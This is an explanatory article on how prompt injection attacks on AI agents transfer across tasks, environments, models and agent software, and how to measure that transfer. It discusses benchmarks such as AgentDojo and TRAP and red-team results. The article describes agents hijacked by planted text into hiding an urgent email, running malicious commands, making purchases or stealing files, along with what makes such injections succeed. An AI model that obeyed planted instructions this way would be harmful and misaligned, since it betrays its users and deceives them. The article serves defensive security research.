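# Why prompt injection attacks generalize across AI agents and models

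## What is prompt injection, and what does it mean for an attack to generalize?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or the company that deployed it. The text can be in an email, a web page, a shared document or a code comment. The attack became more serious once companies gave language models tools, because a model that can send email or move money for its user can also do so for an attacker.

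Some prompt injections work only in the setting they were written for, while others generalize to tasks, software and models their writer never saw. Why they generalize matters to defenders, who mostly test against attacks they already know and hope the results hold for the rest.

A Twitter user wrote of a "prompt-injection attack" in May 2022, but the name caught on only that September, after Riley Goodside posted examples of the attack on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Asked to translate a passage into French, GPT-3 instead followed an instruction in the passage to do something else. The software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, independently proposed the same name, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types database code into a form and careless software runs it as part of a command. Programmers can reliably prevent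 SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture then in use.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection misleads people. A database handles commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can train the model to give less weight to text that looks like data, or mark such text for it, but these methods add a distinction that the model doesn't have built in. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully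 prevent prompt injection.

### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, reading results and choosing the next action. The model only produces text, and ordinary software around it does everything else.

The software first assembles an input containing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a description of each available tool, and the user's request. The model reads this input and writes a tool call, such as a request to list the unread messages in an inbox. The software carries out the call and adds both the call and its result to the end of the input. The model then reads the whole input and writes its next action. The loop ends when the model answers the user without calling another tool.

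All the agent's information about its job is in one growing stream of text. Role labels mark each part of the stream as coming from the system, the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post by staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, attributes the weakness to this arrangement because it combines trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single input. How much models rely on the labels is a separate question.

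*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt injection scenario written for a public attack competition. A user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The agent calls its email tool and gets back several messages, including one that looks like marketing. The attacker controls part of that message's body and has used it to tell the agent to mark another email, about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the agent makes one extra tool call and then gives the user a tidy summary that omits the deadline.

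Each step is ordinary. Users do ask assistants to mark messages as read, the email tool returned exactly what was in the inbox, and the software ran the calls it received. The only problem is that the instruction came from someone who had no right to give it.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct injection, the attacker is the user. For example, someone using a company's translation service might enter text that overrides the company's instructions to the model. In indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in outside content that the model will read while working for someone else, as in the email example. CAISI calls indirect injection against an agent "agent hijacking."

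*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications that the researchers built on GPT-4. In the attacks the paper describes, an attacker can leave text on a public page for a search to retrieve, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it themselves. The attacker can also use a small first injection to have the model fetch a larger one from elsewhere. In Bing Chat's browser sidebar, instructions on a web page affected the model even when the person viewing the page couldn't see them.

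Indirect attackers particularly need attacks that generalize. Someone attacking a chatbot directly can read the reply and try another wording, but someone who plants text on a web page may never learn which agent read it, what task the agent was doing, or what happened as a result. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV asking for approval. If the applicant sends the same CV to ten employers, each with different screening software, the hidden text is of little use unless it works on systems the applicant knows nothing about.

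Most experiments make the attacker's task easier than that. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. The organisers regard their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, and make no claim about how often attacks happen in the real world.

A jailbreak is a different kind of attack, in which a user's prompt gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2025), in the running series of posts *Prompt injection*, says an attack is prompt injection only if it involves concatenation, meaning the joining of trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. However, a report by NIST, the US standards agency, classifies jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls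 a misclassification.

The distinction matters because much of what researchers know about attacks passing between language models comes from jailbreaks, which face different obstacles from injections. A jailbreak has to get past refusal training, whereas an injection often asks for something the model would do if its own user asked, such as forwarding a file. If jailbreaks pass from one model to another because developers train refusals in similar ways, that gives no reason to expect the same of an injection that never triggers a refusal. Defences against jailbreaks may not work against injections either. Willison points out that a filter trained on jailbreaks may catch a disguised request for a weapon recipe but let through a plain sentence asking an assistant to forward sales figures to a stranger.

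Prompt injection and jailbreaking also overlap. Some attackers want a model to do things it would refuse to do for anyone, so their injection must also jailbreak the model. Willison also notes that optimised strings from jailbreak research can break defences against injection, especially those that use another model as a detector. Jailbreak findings are therefore a good source of hypotheses about injection, but each hypothesis needs to be tested separately on agents.

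### AgentDojo, the standard test design

Many of those tests use the *AgentDojo* framework (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) or a variant of it. *AgentDojo* has four simulated environments: a bank, a travel agency, a Slack messaging account, and an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage. Each environment has tools that read and change its data, a list of legitimate requests called user tasks, and a list of attackers' goals called injection tasks. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives 629 test cases in the original version.

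| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

For example, a user might ask how many appointments they have today, while an attacker wants a security code from the user's inbox. The environment contains placeholders for injected text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the description of a calendar entry. The designers recorded a correct sequence of tool calls for every user task, so they can make sure the injected text is somewhere the agent will look. After the agent runs as normal, a short program inspects the environment to determine whether the agent sent the code to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed checks over a language model judge because an injection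 that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge as well.

These runs produce three figures. The first is the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody is attacking. The second is the share of attacked cases in which it still solves the user's task without harmful side effects. The third, and the most quoted, is the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

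The 629 cases in the table cover only 27 attacker goals, each paired with 16 to 40 user tasks. Success in hundreds of cases therefore shows that an attack works across many user requests, but it is much weaker evidence that the attack works for many different attacker goals.

An attack's success rate also depends on both whether the agent tries to follow the planted instruction and whether it manages to carry it out. One general-purpose attack on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases but in none of the cases for one travel goal. That goal required two unrelated actions, booking a hotel and sending an email containing personal data, and the agent often managed just one of them. Among the models of 2024, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this is because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they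 tried to carry it out. An attack can therefore fail to transfer to a second model simply because that model isn't capable enough to complete the task.

AgentDojo is still in use and has grown. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 task pairs and describes a further check that gives the agent the injection task as a user's request, to see whether the agent can do it at all. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in the same four environments. CAISI added more harmful goals, including running a program from an unknown address and sending out a user's cloud files in bulk. The original framework does not cover agents that write code or operate a computer through its screen, so results for those agents have to come from other sources.

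### What carries over, and what does the carrying

An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model or environment it wasn't developed for. The source is the model or environment where the attacker developed the attack, and the target is the one where someone then tries it. "This attack generalizes" can mean at least four things, depending on what changes between the source and the target.

The smallest change is a new task, where the agent and tools stay the same but the user's request or the attacker's goal is different. CAISI tested this by developing attacks on a random subset of the Workspace user tasks and scoring them on the rest. A new environment is a larger change because the tools and data are also different. CAISI tested this by using its Workspace attacks in the travel, Slack and banking environments. Researchers can also keep the setting fixed and change the model, by taking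 attacks that worked on one company's model and trying them on another's.

The widest change is to a different deployment, meaning a model together with its system prompt, tools, surrounding software and defences. Results for a model and for a deployment can differ greatly. Debenedetti and colleagues gave GPT-4o a simple tool filter, which makes the model pick the tools it needs before it reads any outside content and removes its access to the others. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%. The model itself had not changed and may have been just as likely to follow planted text, but in most cases it no longer had the tool the attacker needed. In 17% of cases, the filter could not prevent the attack this way because the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attacker's.

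What is transferred from source to target also matters. The simplest case is a fixed text, repeated character for character. Such a text can contain details specific to its source. In AgentDojo, an attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 45.8% of cases when it addressed the model neutrally, and in 23.7% when it addressed the model as Claude, a rival company's model.

A template leaves such details open for the attacker to fill in for each case. Each of AgentDojo's own attacks, for example, is a small function that takes the attacker's goal and returns text for the placeholders. A strategy is a more general idea, such as making planted text look like a message from the user, which people can word in many ways. A universal attack is a text or template that works across many tasks or models with little change.

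An attack can also generalize through its method rather than its text. An automated attacker is a program that writes new text for each target, often by trying a version, checking the result and revising. In an October 2025 paper summarised by Willison, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere used general search and training methods against 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. They tailored their attacks to each defence, which is called an adaptive attack.

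If one fixed text beats two models, the models probably share a weakness that the text exploits. If an automated attacker beats both with different texts, each model may have its own weakness that the attacker was good at finding. This difference matters to defenders because a filter can block a known text, and perhaps a known template, but is much less able to recognize an attack with new wording.

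The less access attackers have to a model, the more they depend on transfer. NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's knowledge. An attacker with white-box access can inspect the model's internals and calculate how a change in the text would alter its output, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Outsiders have at best black-box access to a company's closed model, but they can develop an attack on a model whose internals are public and then try it on the closed one. The job applicant with the hidden text has even less access, and can't test anything on the employers' systems before sending the CV.

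## How is transfer measured, and how much of a transfer figure is arithmetic?

Researchers usually measure transfer with a transfer rate, which is the share of successful attacks on the source model that also succeed on the target model. If 50 attacks succeed on the source and 20 of them also succeed on the target, the transfer rate is 40%.

Two models with a high transfer rate between them may well share a weakness, but the rate also depends on how vulnerable the target is to attacks in general, whether the test cases were easy to attack on every model, and how the researchers picked the attacks.

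### The TRAP benchmark

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested web agents on working copies of six sites (Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork). They wrote three ordinary user tasks for each site, such as finding a new deadline in an email or summarising a job candidate's profile. They planted the injected text where an outsider could plausibly write, for example in a review or in the location field of a calendar event.

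Each injected text combined one of seven techniques for persuading people, such as an appeal to authority or to what others have done, with one of five techniques known to work on language models. That makes 35 templates, and pairing each with each of the 18 user tasks gives 630 cases. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link that led to the attacker's site. Because this took only one click, an agent that tried to follow the text could hardly fail for lack of skill. Such failures are a problem in tests where the attacker's goal takes more steps.

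All six models date from between February and August 2025.

| Model | User tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks (of 630) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 80 | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 104 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 128 | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 171 | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 192 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 273 | 43% |

Korgul and colleagues then calculated the transfer rate for every ordered pair of models. In the matrix below, rows are source models, columns are target models, and the figures are percentages.

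| Source | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 73.8 | 90.0 | 81.2 | 78.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56.7 | – | 77.9 | 68.3 | 72.1 | 76.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56.2 | 63.3 | – | 69.5 | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 | 41.5 | 52.0 | – | 67.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 39.1 | 47.9 | 59.9 | – | 76.0 |
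| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.0 | 29.3 | 39.2 | 47.6 | 53.5 | – |

Injections that beat GPT-5 also beat the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that beat DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that injections transfer more often when the source model is more robust, and that the injections that beat the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that beat weaker ones.

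### Why the matrix is lopsided

Eighty injections succeeded against GPT-5, 273 against DeepSeek-R1, and 71 against both. The transfer rate from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 is therefore 71/80, or 88.8%, and the rate in the other direction is 71/273, or 26.0%.

The same is true of every pair in the matrix. When two models face the same set of attacks, the number that succeed against both is the same in either direction, so the ratio between the two transfer rates must equal the ratio between the models' total successful attacks (here 273 to 80, or about 3.4). The asymmetry therefore reflects only the difference in their overall success rates.

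The size of the overlap is a real finding, though, because the totals didn't require 71 of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5 to work on DeepSeek-R1 too. The claim that the injections that work on GPT-5 are roughly a subset of those that work on DeepSeek-R1 still holds.

In the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues also found that attacks transferred better from robust models to weak ones than from weak models to robust ones, which CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* lists among the key findings. Each source model had its own collection of attacks, so the totals don't exactly determine the ratio between the two directions. But a target that is vulnerable to most attacks will have high transfer rates from nearly every source.

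### Comparing the rate with chance

The chance baseline for a transfer rate is the share of all injections that succeed against the target model. For DeepSeek-R1, the baseline is 43%. If the 80 injections that succeeded against GPT-5 were a random draw from the 630, about 43% of them would also succeed against DeepSeek-R1. The actual transfer rate is 88.8%, about twice the baseline. The rate from GPT-5 to Llama 4 Maverick is lower, at 73.8%, but it is more than four times the baseline of about 17%.

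Only the transfer above chance needs explaining. In TRAP, transfer is above chance for all 15 pairs of models, at about 1.8 to 4.5 times the baseline. Unlike the transfer rate, this ratio is the same in both directions.

| Pair | Injections that beat both | Overlap if unrelated | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick | 59 | 13 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 72 | 16 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
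| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B | 115 | 52 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 | 71 | 35 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | 74 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The last column matters because the ratio has a ceiling. A transfer rate can't exceed 100%, so with a baseline of 43% it can be at most 2.3 times chance. GPT-5's overlap with DeepSeek-R1 came closer to the maximum of 80 than its overlap with Llama 4 Maverick did, even though the ratio was lower (2.0 versus 4.5). The higher ratio therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 has more in common with Llama 4 Maverick.

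Researchers who compare image classifiers with people have the same difficulty. Two observers who each get 95% of images right, independently of each other, will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of them, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) works out, so raw agreement mostly restates accuracy. The usual correction, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) calls error consistency, is Cohen's kappa:

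κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when errors coincide only as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they coincide completely. For TRAP, it is 0.26 for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.58 for GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick. As *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) discusses, kappa also has a ceiling, because two systems with very different error rates can't make all the same errors. For these two pairs, the ceilings are 0.32 and 0.85. No single number removes the effect of unequal error totals, so it is probably best to publish the counts.

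Some papers use "transfer" for a different quantity. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks, also divides an attack's success rate on the target model by its success rate on the source model, and finds that this ratio averages more than 1 for several attacks. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 in TRAP, the ratio would be 3.4 in one direction and 0.3 in the other. Because it uses only each model's total, it would be the same even if no injection had succeeded against both models.

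### When the setting does the work

Some test cases may be easier for every attacker, so even an overlap well above chance doesn't show that two models share a weakness. Software engineers had the same problem when they tried to make critical systems safer. They had several teams write the same program separately and let the finished programs vote on each output. This method works best if the programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that the programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

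The proof starts from the difficulty of each input x, written θ(x), which is the share of all programs people might write that would fail on it. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate of joint failure that independence predicts. The second term is zero only when difficulty does not vary. Otherwise it raises that rate, even though the teams never communicated.

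The same arithmetic applies to agents. In a hypothetical benchmark, half the attacks have a 40% chance of succeeding against any model and the other half never succeed. On average, 20% of the attacks succeed against each model. If two models behave independently on each attack, 8% of the attacks succeed against both. The transfer rate is therefore 40%, twice the baseline, only because half the attacks could never succeed.

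In TRAP, attacks seem to have worked much more often with buttons than with links. Buttons accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures and 191 of DeepSeek-R1's 273. TRAP alternated the two forms, and if each appeared in about half of the 630 cases, DeepSeek-R1 clicked around 61% of the buttons and 26% of the links. A random set of 80 injections with the same mix of buttons and links as GPT-5's failures would then succeed against DeepSeek-R1 about 47 times, rather than the 35 expected without this adjustment. The actual overlap of 71 is still well above 47, but the difference between buttons and links accounts for roughly a third of the apparent excess. For GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, the same adjustment raises the expected overlap from 13 to about 19, against an actual 59.

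Buttons and links did not appear under identical conditions in the main benchmark, so Korgul and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They tried each of 35 injections once with a button and once with a link, all on a single task in the Gmail copy.

| Model | Success with a button | Success with a link |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 46% | 6% |

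The location of the text had an even larger effect. On the LinkedIn copy, the researchers used three models with public weights to compare four places where an attacker might write. When the user's request told the agent where to look, success ranged from 1% for a random post in the feed to 59% for the "About" section of the relevant profile. The tasks involved judging a person from their profile, so an agent doing its job would read that section closely. Most of the main benchmark used a single location per site. If agents tended to skim past that location, injections there would have failed against all six models, and the models' results would have looked alike for a reason that has little to do with the wording.

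An injection's wording can also fit one task better than another. Korgul and colleagues rewrote up to a fifth of the text in two sets of injections to refer to the user's request. Across the six models, successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on a calendar task and from 14 to 35 on a food delivery task. On the food delivery task, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0% to 31%, while GPT-5 stayed at zero and DeepSeek-R1 fell slightly. An attack may therefore fail in a new environment because its wording no longer fits the task, even if the model is just as susceptible to planted instructions.

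Using the same attacks in many settings and subtracting what is common to all models can reduce this problem. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this for jailbreaks on small, billion-parameter models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They wrapped 91 attack templates around 300 harmful requests. For each model, they estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then removed both effects and examined what remained.

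Some pairs of models shared a pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, while others came from separate runs on the same data. Before the subtraction, the correlation between models' weak points was 0.21 higher for pairs that shared a run. Afterwards, the difference was 0.53. Strong templates and easy requests had made models from separate runs look much more alike than they were.

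TRAP's transfer matrix has no such correction, though its design would suit one because it tests every template on every task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models also tend to choose the same wrong answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Some of the excess overlap in attack results could therefore come from this general similarity between models.

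### Selection, reruns and judges

TRAP tested every model against every injection. Competitions rarely allow that, because participants write hundreds of thousands of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues reran only a sample of 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded on at least one model. During the competition, 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, succeeded, compared with 45% of the selected attacks. The second figure is higher because the sample excluded failed attempts, which made up most of the competition.

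The mix of source models also affects the average transfer rate. The sample contained 344 attacks that had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. A sample with equal numbers from each source model would have produced different transfer rates on the same targets.

Selecting successful attacks has another effect, which lowers the transfer rates. Language models choose their output partly at random, so an attack that worked once may have succeeded by luck. When Dziemian and colleagues retried the selected attacks on the models where they had originally worked, many failed. If half of a set of attacks succeed when repeated on their source model, a 40% transfer rate to another model is close to the best anyone could expect, since an exact copy of the source would give only 50%.

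Chang and colleagues found something similar even with stricter selection. Of the jailbreak prompts that worked on one model at least 90% of the time, only 75% met the same standard on a near-identical model, trained from the same base with the safety examples in a different order. Elsewhere in the study, they controlled for luck by choosing the most effective prompts on half of a model's responses and scoring that model on the other half.

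When Korgul and colleagues repeated a sample of 120 TRAP cases three times, the overall success rate varied by less than three points, but on at least one injection Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked in one run and ignored the text in another. Transfer rates depend on which injections succeed, and that can change between runs even when the overall success rate stays nearly the same.

Participants in the competition could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge may inflate transfer. The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts. Five groups of near-identical attacks worked across several scenarios and models, and four of those groups each came from a single person. An attack recorded as a success on one model may therefore have started as an attack on another, so it would be no surprise if it also worked on the earlier model.

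Automated attackers can also bias comparisons between models. Gray Swan, which hosted the competition, used Shade, its program for writing injections, to test a new model for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report warns against comparing the results across models for two reasons. Shade had been trained against Anthropic's Claude models, so its attacks may work best on them. The tests also replayed the earlier steps of a recorded session on each new model, which can make a model behave unexpectedly because it didn't generate those steps itself.

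Finally, someone or something has to decide whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for what happens when the judge makes mistakes. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is:

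measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

Low success rates make false positives more serious. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time, and the judge correctly labels 90% of successes but mislabels 1% of failures as successes. The measured success rate is then about 1.9%, and over half of the recorded successes are false. If researchers test these recorded successes on other models, most will fail, and transfer will look worse than it is.

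Judging errors are a greater risk in jailbreak studies than in agent studies, because a judge has to decide whether a response counts as compliance. Using an automatic judge, Chang and colleagues measured average vulnerability at 53%, but an audit lowered the figure to 28%. TRAP only records whether the agent clicked. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check the agent's actions in 39 of their 41 scenarios, but in most of them a language model also had to score how well the agent's reply concealed the attack. The researchers had not tuned the pass mark for that score on their data.

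### Repeated attempts

A success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one jailbreak method got 392 attempts at each prompt and the other got one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. They also tested Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model, by sending harmful requests with no jailbreak and sampling 50 responses to each. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model,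 with a similar number of attempts but a different judge.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p is constant, but usually neither is quite true. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested injections against a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and estimated that an attacker who varied the prompt had a 99.6% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. The estimate for resending the same prompt was lower, at 93.6%, because a prompt that has failed once is more likely than average to fail again.

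Variation between cases matters more. If 100 cases each have a 10% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts will succeed at least once in about 65 of them. If half have a 20% chance and half have none, the average is still 10%, but the number of cases falls to about 45. If ten cases always succeed and the rest never do, the number stays at ten however many attempts the attacker makes. For the same reason, CAISI's 25 attempts at each of five attacker goals raised average success only from 57% to 80%, when the formula with p at 57% would predict almost 100%.

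Transfer rates are sensitive to the number of tries allowed on each model, because attackers often get many tries at the source and one at the target. Suppose every attack has a 5% chance of succeeding per attempt on some model, and a researcher gives each attack twenty tries and keeps those that succeed at least once. If the researcher then tests the kept attacks on an identical copy of the model, the transfer rate is 5% with one try per attack and 64% with twenty.

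## Does an attack made in one environment work in another?

CAISI tested this in an experiment it published in January 2025. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The model and its scores are now out of date, but the design is still useful because CAISI kept the model the same and changed the environment.

The strongest existing attack in AgentDojo hijacked this agent in 11% of cases. Red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the Workspace tasks they had held back during development.

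The team scored the attacks on held-out tasks, so wording that only suited a few user requests can't explain their success. The attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments. CAISI concludes that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of the environment they are attacking.

That conclusion goes a little beyond what the experiment shows. All four environments belong to one framework, so the same software assembled the agent's input in each. A red teamer who had learned how that software presents a tool result in Workspace already knew roughly how it would present one in banking. The attacks still worked when the tools, data and tasks changed, but CAISI did not test them on different agent software.

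The success rate also depended heavily on the attacker's goal. CAISI looked separately at five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time. The agent often ran a malicious program when told to, but rarely finished stealing the files.

After 25 attempts at each attack, average success had reached 80%, which left about a fifth of the cases where every attempt had failed. If an attack had a 10% chance of success per attempt, all 25 attempts would fail only about 7% of the time, so most of those cases must have had a lower chance than that. On some tasks, attacks almost always fail, however often the attacker tries. Attacker goals differ between AgentDojo's environments, so an attack's success rate can differ between them just because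 the goals are easier or harder.

### Changing the software around the model

Coding agents, which write programs and can run commands on the user's computer, are a harder test because each product has its own system prompt, tools and layout. In *QueryIPI*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to make five of these agents run a harmful command by planting text in the description of an external tool that the user adds. Tool descriptions are part of every input, so the planted text reaches the model whatever the user asks for.

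The researchers built simulations of the five products from leaked system prompts and tool definitions, and ran them on Claude Sonnet 4. They used an automated search to generate malicious descriptions for each product, then tested the same descriptions with other models. The table gives the attack success rate, as a percentage, for each pairing of product and model. All four models date from 2025.

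| Model | Cursor | Copilot | Cline | Trae | Windsurf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (source) | 92 | 85 | 95 | 89 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 0 | 95 | 29 | 15 |
| Grok 4 | 52 | 1 | 14 | 24 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 23 | 2 | 34 |

Attack success averaged 26% across the 15 pairings with a new model, but most pairings weren't close to that average. With GPT-5 as the model, success ranged from 0% in the simulated Copilot to 95% in the simulated Cline. The descriptions were written separately for each product, so the GPT-5 results show how much the success of one attack method can vary with the software around a model. They don't show whether the same text works in different products.

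In Copilot, the attack worked on the source model but almost never on any other. Xie and colleagues attribute this to Copilot's layout, which puts all the tool descriptions in one unstructured line. They think the search found text that suited the particular way Claude Sonnet 4 processed that line. This is plausible, but they did not rerun the test with a more structured layout, so other differences between the products could also be responsible.

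Xie and colleagues then tried the attack on the real products. The best descriptions from the simulations succeeded about 50% of the time, down from 87% in simulation. An older method with handwritten descriptions fell from 50% to 2%. They attribute the drops to the products' undisclosed defences and other differences between the simulations and the real software.

An injection's success can even depend on where it enters the input. Xie and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which injections designed for tool results almost never worked as tool descriptions. They suggest that a model is already attending to a tool's result when it arrives, whereas a description competes for the model's attention with the user's request, the system prompt and every other tool.

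StakeBench, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Who Pays the Price?*, allows a cleaner comparison between agents because it keeps the injections the same. They placed the injections in the reviews, ratings and product information of a simulated online shop, and tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with two models from 2025. NanoBrowser has separate modules for planning and navigating pages, while BrowserUse runs a single agent in a loop.

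| Agent software | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | 42% | 69% |
| BrowserUse | 53% | 54% |

Attacks succeeded more often on BrowserUse than on NanoBrowser with GPT-5, but less often with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Averaged over the two models, the products' success rates are almost equal, so neither is safer in general. Changing the model shifted the success rate by 27 points in NanoBrowser and by less than one point in BrowserUse. Wang and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on the combination of model and software, so evaluators should test complete systems.

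Each percentage comes from 468 runs, but those runs use only 13 templates in one shop, so the exact gaps might not hold elsewhere. A language model judged the outcomes and agreed with human annotators on 91% of the runs they checked.

### Fit with the user's task

Wang and colleagues sorted their attacks by victim. Attacks that harmed sellers, such as distorted reviews or malicious cancellations, succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs, depending on the agent software. Attacks that harmed the user, such as unwanted purchases and leaks of personal data, succeeded in about 50%. Attacks on sellers also disrupted the user's task more often, in 35% to 39% of runs compared with about 19% for attacks on users, so a user who only checks that the task was completed would often miss an attack on themselves.

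Whether the victim was a seller or a user may not explain these differences, because the two kinds of attack also had different goals and templates. A smaller experiment controlled for this better by starting from one template for inducing a purchase and varying how closely the attacker's goal resembled the user's request.

| Attacker's goal | BrowserUse | NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a product from the category the user wanted | 71% | 79% |
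| Buy a product from another category | 31% | 28% |
| Do something other than buy a product | 6% | 28% |

Tailoring the injected text to the user's request also raised success in TRAP. An injection moved to a new environment may therefore lose much of its effect because its goal no longer resembles the agent's task. For example, an instruction to buy something, which is ordinary in a shopping task, would be out of place when the agent is tidying a calendar.

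Whether an attack fits its environment depends partly on the model. In another test, Wang and colleagues planted a hostile review with either a matching low rating or a contradictory high one. The contradictory rating cut the attack's success rate from 56% to 19% with GPT-5 but made no difference with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the rate was 86% in both cases. GPT-5's sensitivity to the mismatch is little use as a defence, because whoever writes the review also chooses the rating.

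An injection can also fail because the agent never reaches it. One group of attacks succeeded 97% of the time when BrowserUse began at the planted text, but 71% of the time when it began at the shop's home page and had to find the product itself. The runs suggest that the agent often went wrong before it reached the injection, and was no more resistant once it got there. An attack that succeeds less often in an environment with longer tasks may therefore succeed more often there against a more competent agent.

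### The same approach in unrelated jobs

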